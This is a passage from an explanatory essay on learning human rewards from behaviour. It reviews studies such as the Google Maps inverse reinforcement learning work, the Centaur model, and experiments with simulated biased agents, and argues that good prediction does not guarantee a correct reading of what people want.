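A model can pass this test and still get people's wants wrong. Steinhardt explains this using latent variables, which are quantities in a model that never appear in the data. If some setting of the model matches people's behaviour, fitting the model for predictive accuracy will find that setting, given enough data and some technical conditions. If no setting matches, it isn't clear what it would mean for one to be right.

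The simplest example is fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose y is the square of x. A researcher with data between x = 0 and x = 1 gets a slope of 1, and a researcher with data between x = 4 and x = 5 gets a slope of 9. Each line predicts new points from its own range fairly well, and more data will make both researchers more confident in their slopes, but no single slope is correct. At x = 5, the first line predicts about 4.8, but the true value is 25.

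In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) call misspecification the norm in economics and point out that different ways of fitting a wrong model estimate different quantities. They reviewed recent applications of one common method in the *American Economic Review* and found little formal testing of whether the models were correct.

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable learner wouldn't stick with a straight line, but would try a quadratic, see that it fits better, and keep going until it found a model that seemed correct. This works for the curve, where the line visibly fits badly, but not when the data lack the information that would expose the mistake.

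Steinhardt's example of this is a shopper who likes cold drinks on warm days, in data that don't include the temperature. Suppose half of all days are warm, and she picks iced tea over hot tea nine times in ten on warm days and one time in ten on cool days. A model fitted to these data predicts that she will pick iced tea 50 per cent of the time, which will be the right frequency in any held-out month. Under the Boltzmann formula, this means that she is indifferent between the two drinks, although she has a strong preference on any actual day. If the data record whether she is wearing sunglasses, the fitted model may treat sunglasses as a cause of her wanting cold drinks. Its predictions will improve, but they will fail when she wears sunglasses in cold weather, such as when she goes skiing.

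Steinhardt's partial remedy is to ask for good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. That would expose both the straight line and the sunglasses. Any part of a reward function that could affect behaviour in one of those situations would have to be right. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, since we usually don't see what would have happened.

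### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe more specific ways to misunderstand a person while predicting them well. A modeller can be wrong about which actions were available. If someone never does something because they can't, a modeller who thinks they can will infer that they strongly dislike it. Even recognising an action takes some theory. Suppose a video shows somebody attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions would record a punch, and an IRL program would treat the punch as evidence of what the pilot values. Whether it is evidence depends on what the pilot was thinking, which the video doesn't show.

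A modeller can also be wrong about what the person knew. Someone who walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed will seem to have wanted a walk if the modeller assumes they knew. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Someone who often resets their passwords because they forget them may seem to enjoy doing so.

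Long-term plans are harder still. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1 whichever day they do it, and finishing earlier is very slightly better, so a rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a program that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 to this person. When the person did the work on day nine, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

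In their other example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of days correctly. A model with the right goal could get all 100 right, but if it wrongly predicts two days off, it gets 98. Choosing the more accurate model would then give the wrong reward, and the mistake would show only when somebody offered the person a short cut to the goal.

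A model that captures a person's goal may not predict their behaviour better than one that doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that it would, because someone working towards a goal goes about the work differently from someone doing it for fun, but they point out that a similar expectation failed in linguistics. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that predicted the next word best treated text as a plain sequence. Later language models don't build in trees either, and they predict text far better than anything available when Steinhardt and Evans wrote.

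Websites hold short records of huge numbers of people, which makes it hard to tell a change in one person's plans from a difference between people. Longer records have systematic gaps. For example, a log may show that a student read course notes every evening but omit the exam the student was preparing for.

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the Google Maps study that Rawat and Rust cite, learned a reward function from 110 million trips and tested its recommendations on 10 million trips from different dates. The reward function scores each stretch of road by features such as travel time, distance and surface, then adds a separate adjustment for each stretch. It has 360 million parameters in total. The program recommends the route with the highest total reward.

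The reported 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality" means that the recommended route more often exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent of trips, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The baseline was the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24 per cent gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine metropolitan areas.

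Quality here means agreement with the routes people took, so the score doesn't show whether another route would have suited them better. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them were presumably following the app's earlier suggestions.

One of the learned rewards illustrates Steinhardt's worry. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This corrected for the map's error and improved the recommendations, but anyone who interpreted the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like going through that gate.

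The study also compared several human models. The table shows the best result for each when predicting car trips in the nine metropolitan areas.

| Assumption about drivers | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| They always take the best route | 48.5% |
| They make noisy choices, judging each turn by the best route that starts with it | 49.9% |
| They make noisy choices, judging each turn by all the routes that start with it | 50.1% |
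| They consider all routes for a limited distance, then assume the best route from there | 50.3% |

The last assumption did best, and the study suggests that this may be because people plan that way. But a lead of about a quarter of a percentage point is weak evidence about how people think, and the study's threshold for statistical significance was a p-value of 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05. The test is stronger evidence against the first assumption, that drivers never deviate from the best route, than it is for the last.

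Which of the other three is right may not matter for recommending routes on existing roads. According to the study, some of the learned rewards won't reflect what travellers want.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in psychology experiments of every kind. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They called the result Centaur.

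The researchers held back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. Centaur's average score on these participants' choices was 0.44, where lower is better, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the psychologists' models gave 57 per cent. Centaur scored best in all but one experiment. The models it was compared with included a version of prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles. This version came from a 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues, which used large experiments and machine learning to look for theories of decision-making.

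Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One had the same structure as a training experiment but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61, where lower is better. In another, people chose among three options, while the most similar training experiments had two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98.

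Centaur has no reward function, and nothing in it separates what people want from the mistakes they make. Even a perfect version would only amount to Christiano's lookup table of human behaviour for every situation that psychologists can describe in words, and we would still have made no progress on working out what people want.

Most of Centaur's critics have questioned whether it is a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it models behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory has to rule out some patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, whereas a system like Centaur could learn to reproduce any regular pattern, human or not. Binz and colleagues found that, in a study of economic games, the trained Centaur predicted human players' choices with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35 per cent.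 This doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what Centaur could have learned.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task without training them on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

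#### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of human-like choices. In one of their tasks, the first of two options gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that repeats the person's last choice predicts an adaptable person quite well, since it goes wrong mainly around the switch. When it plays by itself, it tends to stay with its first option after that option has become the worse one.

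Centaur had a milder form of this weakness. It predicted choices in the task better than Llama did, though those choices came from a simple simulated learner, not from people. When it played alone, it adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. So training Centaur to predict people's next choices seems to have made its own behaviour less lifelike here. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not part of its training.

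The two groups disagree about another task, in which players can try an uncertain option to learn about it. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone and found that it earned about as much as people, 54.1 points to their 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how its choices changed over the course of a game and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Both findings can be true, because players can reach similar totals while playing quite differently.

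#### Predictions without the instructions

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did in all four experiments where the task instructions were removed or replaced with an order to always answer "J". Given only the sequence of past answers, it still outperformed them in two. Its scores were worse than with the proper instructions, so it does use them.

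The paper concludes that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The test with the false order is weak evidence for this, because the participants never received that order and a good forecaster should ignore it. The test with only past answers is more informative for reward learning. Centaur had no description of the options or their payoffs, so it can't have inferred people's goals, but it could still predict behaviour better than models built around those goals.

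The original Centaur paper partly answers the complaint that Centaur explains nothing by using the model as a benchmark for models that people can understand. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues started with a simple rule: pick the product with more positive ratings, and break ties by following the best expert. On a measure where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. They then changed the rule to a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), the same group has since developed this into a general method.

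### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, so one could serve as the human model in reward learning. If its predictions overestimated how rational people are, the reward learning system would infer that people wanted the results of their mistakes.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in published experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced the direction of people's biases, but on average their decisions were closer to the optimum than people's were. In one experiment, participants forecast a quantity that changes over time. After a surprise, a rational forecaster would leave the forecast unchanged in a stable environment and move it 94 per cent of the way towards the new figure in an unstable one. People moved 59 per cent of the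 way in the stable environment and 89 per cent in the unstable one. All the language models reacted less than people in both environments. "Too rational" is therefore only a rough description of their error, since they were less rational than people in the unstable environment.

The error can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models simulated people's choices between risky options. They were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Both studies used older models, and current ones may do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) still found systematic differences between language models and people in risky choices, and advises caution about using the models as stand-ins for people.

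How a language model makes its own choices is a separate question from how it predicts people's choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that two of the models it tested chose much more consistently than people in a gambling task, while all the tested models distorted probabilities more than people did. If a model predicted that people would choose as it does, it would therefore be wrong about both how consistently they choose and how much they distort probabilities.

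### What prediction is good for

Prediction tests can rule out human models. A model in which drivers always take the best route predicted their behaviour less accurately than noisier models did, and the first rule for choosing products did not capture a pattern that Centaur captured. But a poor score is evidence against all of a model's assumptions together, and the error may be in a detail. In the example of the 99 boring days, the model that predicted two days off had the correct goal but was wrong about the calendar.

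A model that predicts well is also enough when the aim is only to forecast or imitate behaviour. A city that wants to know how many cars will use a bridge next Tuesday doesn't need to know why people cross it. It would need to know more if it planned to change the roads. Setting Alice's rewards to the logarithm of her policy failed for the same reason, because it didn't show what she would do when circumstances changed.

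Predicting behaviour under changed conditions is a harder test, but a model can pass it and still be wrong about what a smoker values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, perhaps out of denial about the health effects. Steinhardt and Evans still would not want an AI assistant to offer this person cigarettes at random moments.

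### Two ways to help with a tablet

Suppose Ruth takes her blood-pressure tablet on 70 per cent of days, with no visible pattern, and a machine is meant to help her. In one model, she wants the tablet every day but forgets it 30 per cent of the time. In the other, she decides against it on 30 per cent of days because it sometimes makes her feel sick. Both models predict a 70 per cent chance that she takes it on any given day, so both will have an average log loss of about 0.61 on any held-out month in which she keeps this up.

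If Ruth forgets to take her tablets, the machine should set an alarm. Taking a tablet she meant to take might be worth 1 to her, and the annoyance of the alarm might take away 0.1 a day. If the alarm gets her to take three more tablets every ten days, she gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. If she is skipping the tablets on purpose, the alarm only annoys her and she loses 0.1 a day. The machine would then do better to suggest that she ask her doctor about a different drug.

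The machine could try the alarm for a month. If Ruth still takes the tablet on 70 per cent of days, forgetting is probably not the problem. If she starts taking it every day, the simple version of the second model is wrong, because it predicts no change. But the alarm might be making her feel guilty enough to take tablets she doesn't want. A model that includes this guilt predicts the same rise, and under that model the machine should turn the alarm off.

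## Experiments with artificial agents whose goals are known

Nobody can look up what a person really wants, so researchers often test reward learning on artificial demonstrators whose reward functions and biases they choose themselves.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why they didn't use human subjects. Researchers can't assign biases to people, who already have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered. Researchers also have no record of what people want. They could ask, but if they are wrong about which biases affect the answers, they will score the method against the wrong goals and never notice.

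The drawback is that the researchers choose the agent's mistakes. If a method recovers a bias they built into the agent, we learn that it can find that bias in that kind of agent, but not whether people have the bias. We learn more from failures, because a method that can't recover the goal of a simple program with one known bias is unlikely to do better with a person.

### Learning the mistakes from data

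Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having the machine learn the human model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added two. The first is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also isn't enough, since an agent that always does the worst thing for the opposite goal satisfies it too. For the second, they tried assuming either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the machine already knows the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks.

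The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. A move could slip sideways. There were six kinds of agent:

- The optimal agent makes no mistakes.
- The naive hyperbolic discounter sets off for a large reward and gives in to a smaller one on the way, as Alice does.
- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it.
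- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead and may never notice the best reward.
- The overconfident agent underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- The underconfident agent overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

Each agent also had a noisy version, which applied the Boltzmann formula to its own, possibly mistaken, action values. That made twelve demonstrators.

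The learned human model was a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every square, using the reward available there and the discounted value of the best square the agent can go to next. The network has the same structure but learns the weights for each update from data, so it can learn to plan badly in the way the demonstrator does. Because the network is differentiable, the machine can improve both the network and its guess about the rewards by small adjustments.

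Algorithm 1 uses known rewards. It received 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the agent would do in every square of one grid, along with the rewards for 7,000 of them. It used those 7,000 to train the network to predict the observed behaviour from the rewards. It then kept the network fixed and searched for rewards that would explain the other 1,000 demonstrations.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal behaviour and makes an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together until they fit the 8,000 biased demonstrations.

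For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one, without letting it learn anything about the real demonstrator. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner, ordinary value iteration smoothed slightly to make it differentiable. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

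The table also shows how often each method predicted the agent's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The averages come from the paper's results for the individual agents.

| Human model | Reward earned, six agents without noise | Reward earned, six noisy agents | Reward earned, all twelve | Actions predicted in new grids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
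| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% | 24.1% |

### Was learning the bias worth it?

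Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases "is dwarfed by" the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This conclusion seems too strong for their results.

On the optimal agent, for which the exact planner had the right human model, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for Algorithm 1 and 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2. The paper's full table, however, lists 86.2 for a variant of Algorithm 2 that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn, and 88.5 for the version described above. Using a network therefore lowered the reward by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Averaged over all twelve agents, learning the bias gained 7 to 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions, slightly less than that loss. Over all twelve agents, both algorithms also did much better than the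 exact planner.

The exact planner did well whenever the agent's choices had no noise, even if the agent was biased. Its lowest score for these agents was 87.5 per cent. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work in such cases because, if the agent eventually reaches the best square, the machine can identify that square and plan its own way there. A machine can therefore score well without knowing much about the other six squares.

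The noisy agents were harder to learn from, because a machine that treats every stray step as deliberate has to find rewards that would justify it. The exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent for both the plain Boltzmann agent and the noisy overconfident one, but 92.1 per cent for the noisy underconfident one.

Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, the agents that resemble Alice. For these agents, Algorithm 1 recovered almost 99 per cent of the reward, while Algorithm 2 recovered about 76 per cent, no better than the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But Algorithm 1 needed the true rewards for 7,000 tasks, which somebody would have to supply if the demonstrator were human.

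### Good predictions from worthless rewards

Without the optimal start, Algorithm 2 predicted the agents' actions better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner recovered the optimal agent's goal almost perfectly but predicted only 26 per cent of that agent's actions, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among the five possible actions. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction accuracy but doesn't explain why the methods rank so differently on the two measures.

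A researcher who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred useless rewards. The walls had moved in this test, which made it harder than predicting held-out choices in the same environment.

The network can predict well with useless rewards because joint training does not require high numbers to mark the squares the agent wants. Training could, for example, produce a sign-flipped decomposition, in which the network steers towards low numbers and the best square has the lowest one. Exact reversals would give strongly negative scores, so the scores near zero suggest that the numbers were scrambled in less regular ways. The score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrations.

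Because Algorithm 2 starts from an optimal planner, a high number initially means "go here", and the small adjustments that follow tend to preserve this meaning. The starting point therefore acts as an assumption that the demonstrator is roughly competent. The later adjustments also matter, because without them Algorithm 2 is just the network that assumes optimality, which averaged 67.0 per cent.

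### Giving the machine the right bias

Shah and colleagues used the same exact planner for all twelve agents, so they didn't measure how well a machine would do with an exact model of the right bias. Chan and colleagues did. They started from the equation behind value iteration:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The value of a state is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. Changing one part of this equation at a time produced eight kinds of biased agent.

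| Part of the equation | Resulting bias |
| --- | --- |
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of the next state | Optimism or pessimism; overestimating one's control over chance |
| Reward | Weighing losses differently from gains, with large amounts compressed |
| Adding present and future rewards | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | A low discount factor; planning a fixed number of steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

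The experiments used 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The machine observed up to 30 steps of an agent's behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each function. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true function, so lower was better. Giving all 64 functions equal probability, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would score 4.16.

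When the machine assumed Boltzmann rationality for an agent with some other bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour. For example, in a five-by-five grid, a myopic agent goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for it to notice. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

The machine could avoid this without a perfect model. It often did much better than with Boltzmann rationality when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two types of myopia, assuming a low discount factor for an agent that planned only a few steps ahead, or the other way round.

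This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee of a good answer. Their proof relies on rewards that cancel out at exactly one discount factor, like Ben's in the park, and such rewards were unlikely to be among the 64 candidates in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

### Mistakes that reveal what an agent wants

Chan and colleagues found that, for seven of the eight biases, a machine that knew the bias learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias. The exception was the bias that distorts gains and losses. They had expected the rational agent to be the easiest to learn from.

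For example, suppose a distant reward in the grid is worth 4, and the machine has to infer whether a nearer one is worth 1 or 0. A rational agent goes to the distant reward in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't help. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a machine that accounts for this myopia can infer the nearer reward's value from what the agent does.

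The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a car merged into traffic and the machine had to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the machine gave the true function a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. The probability rose to about 44 per cent with five steps and about 50 per cent with three. These figures are geometric averages calculated from the paper's scores. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever its reward function. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their bad driving revealed something about their goals.

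Noise can have the same benefit. Boltzmann noise ranked third in the random environments, behind optimism and a mistaken belief about how much control the agent has over chance events. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some simple choices, a Boltzmann agent's rewards can be fully inferred from how often it picks the worse option, whereas a rational agent's choices give no information about its rewards.

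Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to act myopically when they teach robots. They acknowledge that a machine needs a precise model of a person's bias to learn more from that person than from a rational one. In their simulations, the machine has this model because the researchers wrote both the agent and the machine's description of it.

### Gradual errors

Under Hong and colleagues' theorems, a slightly wrong human model can do either great or limited damage. They ran simulations to test more natural biases. In three small grids, an agent could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer square worth 1. Thirty per cent of moves went astray. Some agents underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily, while the machine assumed that they were noisily rational and used the correct risk and discount factor.

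The researchers started with an unbiased agent and increased its bias in steps. As the agent's behaviour moved away from the machine's model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew, but less than proportionally. They found no sudden jump from a tiny modelling error to a huge error in the reward.

They got similar results in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had trained for only part of the usual time. The partly trained pilots are a useful addition because their mistakes don't come from changing one term in the planning equation.

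In these experiments, the machine had to infer only one number. In Lunar Lander, that number was the landing location, since the machine was already given that the pilot wanted to land. If it had also had to infer whether the pilot was low on fuel or enjoyed hovering, it could have made more kinds of errors. The results agree with the optimistic theorem, but they don't show how the error would grow with a richer set of possible rewards.

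### Agents built from the same equation

The results of these three studies are less independent than they look, because most of the biased agents come from changing the same planning equation, and all three studies include agents that are short-sighted or misjudge probabilities. If a method works for these agents in another grid, we learn little about people who act from habit, forget what they were doing or copy a neighbour.

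Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2 seem to escape this problem only partly. Nobody gave them the list of biases, but their network has the structure of value iteration, and Shah and colleagues made the demonstrators by modifying value iteration, which gave the network an advantage. Shah and colleagues also say that people's systematic mistakes may be completely different from their examples. In a stricter experiment, one group would write the agents and another would infer their goals without knowing how the first group had made them.

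### Real roads, simulated drivers

The more recent *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* attributes mistakes to limited attention instead. A driver notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. Which objects the driver notices depends on how much they matter for the route, how many there are to keep in mind, and a learned habit. For example, someone who has always driven in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

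The study reverses the usual problem by taking the driver's rewards as known and inferring the habits, much as the first stage of Algorithm 1 does. Its first test used 1,000 simulated drivers in small grids, with 125 drives each. The method was good at inferring whether drivers habitually noticed or ignored ice and traffic cones, but had trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that even drivers with a habit of overlooking parked cars usually took them into account, so the habit had little effect on their driving. A dangerous bias can therefore be hard to detect, because the danger limits its effect on behaviour.

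Another test applied ordinary IRL to a driver who tended to ignore ice. The IRL program had the true rewards and could also assume a liking for ice, more randomness or a different discount factor. Its best explanation still fit the driver's behaviour poorly. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted agent mostly avoided one of them and sometimes never reached its destination. Here, unlike with Ruth's tablets, the predictions revealed that the human model was wrong.

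The last test used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A neural network drove the car whose biases the method had to infer, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The researchers gave 215 versions of this driver different biases, and the method recovered them reliably from about 12 minutes of driving per version. The study leaves the test on human drivers to future work, so it did not measure any person's attention.

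### A robot that asks what matters

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a problem like the one with Ruth's tablets. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but their distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

Merker and colleagues modify the Boltzmann formula so that the person can pay a different amount of attention to each aspect of the task:

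P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a whole movement of the arm, φᵢ measures one aspect of it, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that aspect, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour, so someone who cares a lot about an aspect but attends to it inconsistently can move exactly like someone who cares less but attends to it consistently.

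Merker and colleagues' robot looks for aspects that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It tells the person, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes that the person paid high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones. Merker and colleagues tuned the numbers for "high" and "low" on simulated feedback.

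In simulation, the method recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen aspects, and performed almost as well as a version that always asked about the right aspect. But the simulated people followed the same formula that the method uses, and their attention to a neglected aspect was exactly zero.

Merker and colleagues also tested this with twelve people and a real robot arm. They told the participants all four objectives in advance, so the right answer was known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected aspect. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed the person what it would do.

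These figures don't isolate the benefit of asking, because only the first condition used the special attention settings. When the researchers left those settings out, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When they used the settings in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The study had only twelve people, so it may have missed some effect of explanations. But the improvement it measured depended on a human model whose numbers came from simulated people.

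The participants' reports and movements gave that model some support. After an explanation, most said they had concentrated on the aspect the robot named, and the other aspects of their movements varied more. So attention seems to have shifted in the direction the model assumes, though these results don't show whether the settings are the right size.

### Language models with assigned priorities

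Language models are a different kind of test subject because nobody deliberately programmed their mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three language models written priorities and tried to infer those priorities from the models' choices. The 24 priority profiles varied in how much they valued the model's own earnings, a partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment. One profile had no concern for any of these, and the other 23 had numerical targets that the models didn't see.

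The models played three games with a partner that followed a simple rule, and the models could read that rule. In the public goods game, contributing costs the player money but usually raises the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions help prevent a shared loss. In the common-pool game, a resource collapses if the players take too much of it.

Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and decision errors together. The errors included noisy choice, discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. Their starting assumptions favoured competent play, so their method also relied on a version of the premise Algorithm 2 needed.

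The inferred preferences broadly matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. The method clearly distinguished selfish profiles from generous ones but was less accurate for intermediate priorities. The average estimate of the weight on money was 0.47 when the target was one third and 0.48 when it was one half. For the profile that cared only about the environment, the assigned environmental weight was 1, but the estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

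The 0.42 is hard to interpret. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game, the game may not separate the motives well, or the formula for preferences may be wrong. A programmed reward function would rule out the first explanation, but an instruction records only what the researchers asked for, which may differ from the priorities the model acted on. When Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at their targets and fitted only the errors, they predicted held-back choices less well than when they fitted both. We would expect this if the models had departed from their instructions, but fitting the preferences could also compensate for a poor model of the errors.

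There is also no record of the true errors to compare with the fitted ones. A model that contributes little may give no weight to its partner's welfare, or it may give it weight but fail to plan beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues accept that fitting goals and errors together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

In a set of simple one-off choices, models with no assigned priorities seemed to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. Abels and colleagues found that even in the final round, where planning ahead makes no difference, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices had implied, so short-sighted planning can't fully explain the discrepancy.

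The preferences and errors fitted in one game also helped predict choices in another, usually at least as accurately as predictions that assumed optimal play with the assigned priorities. This is some evidence that Abels and colleagues recovered something about the models' goals. The match with the assigned priorities is better evidence, because in Shah and colleagues' grids the method that predicted best in new surroundings had learned almost nothing about the rewards.

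## People whose goal is set by the task

Researchers can assign goals to people as well as to language models. They explain the rules of a game, sometimes pay players for points, and treat the score as each player's reward function. In professional sport, the rules already define winning.

If a player trying to land a spacecraft crashes it, the crash was a mistake, so researchers can study the mistake without inferring the goal at the same time. But a human model also has to predict what the person would do if they wanted something else, and a single game provides little evidence about that.

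### Crashing a spacecraft

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), twelve people played Lunar Lander. The landing pad could be in any of nine places, and the players often crashed. An observer who assumed that they understood the game's physics would have to treat the crashes as noise or conclude that the players wanted to hit the ground. Reddy and colleagues instead assumed that the players usually chose good actions for the physics they believed in. They used a model related to the Boltzmann formula, with action values based on those beliefs. Since the goal was known, their program could adjust settings such as engine power and game speed to find the physics under which the players' actions made the most sense.

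Even a known goal leaves some ambiguity. A player who believed that every button led straight to the pad might press anything, so this belief would explain any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues reduce the problem by using several pad positions and assuming that the player's beliefs stay the same across them. This assumption is a version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan alike across tasks.

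The physics that best explained the players' actions had a slower game speed than the real game. To test this, the program worked out where each button press would have taken the craft in the physics the player seemed to believe in, then took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. It didn't need to know where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

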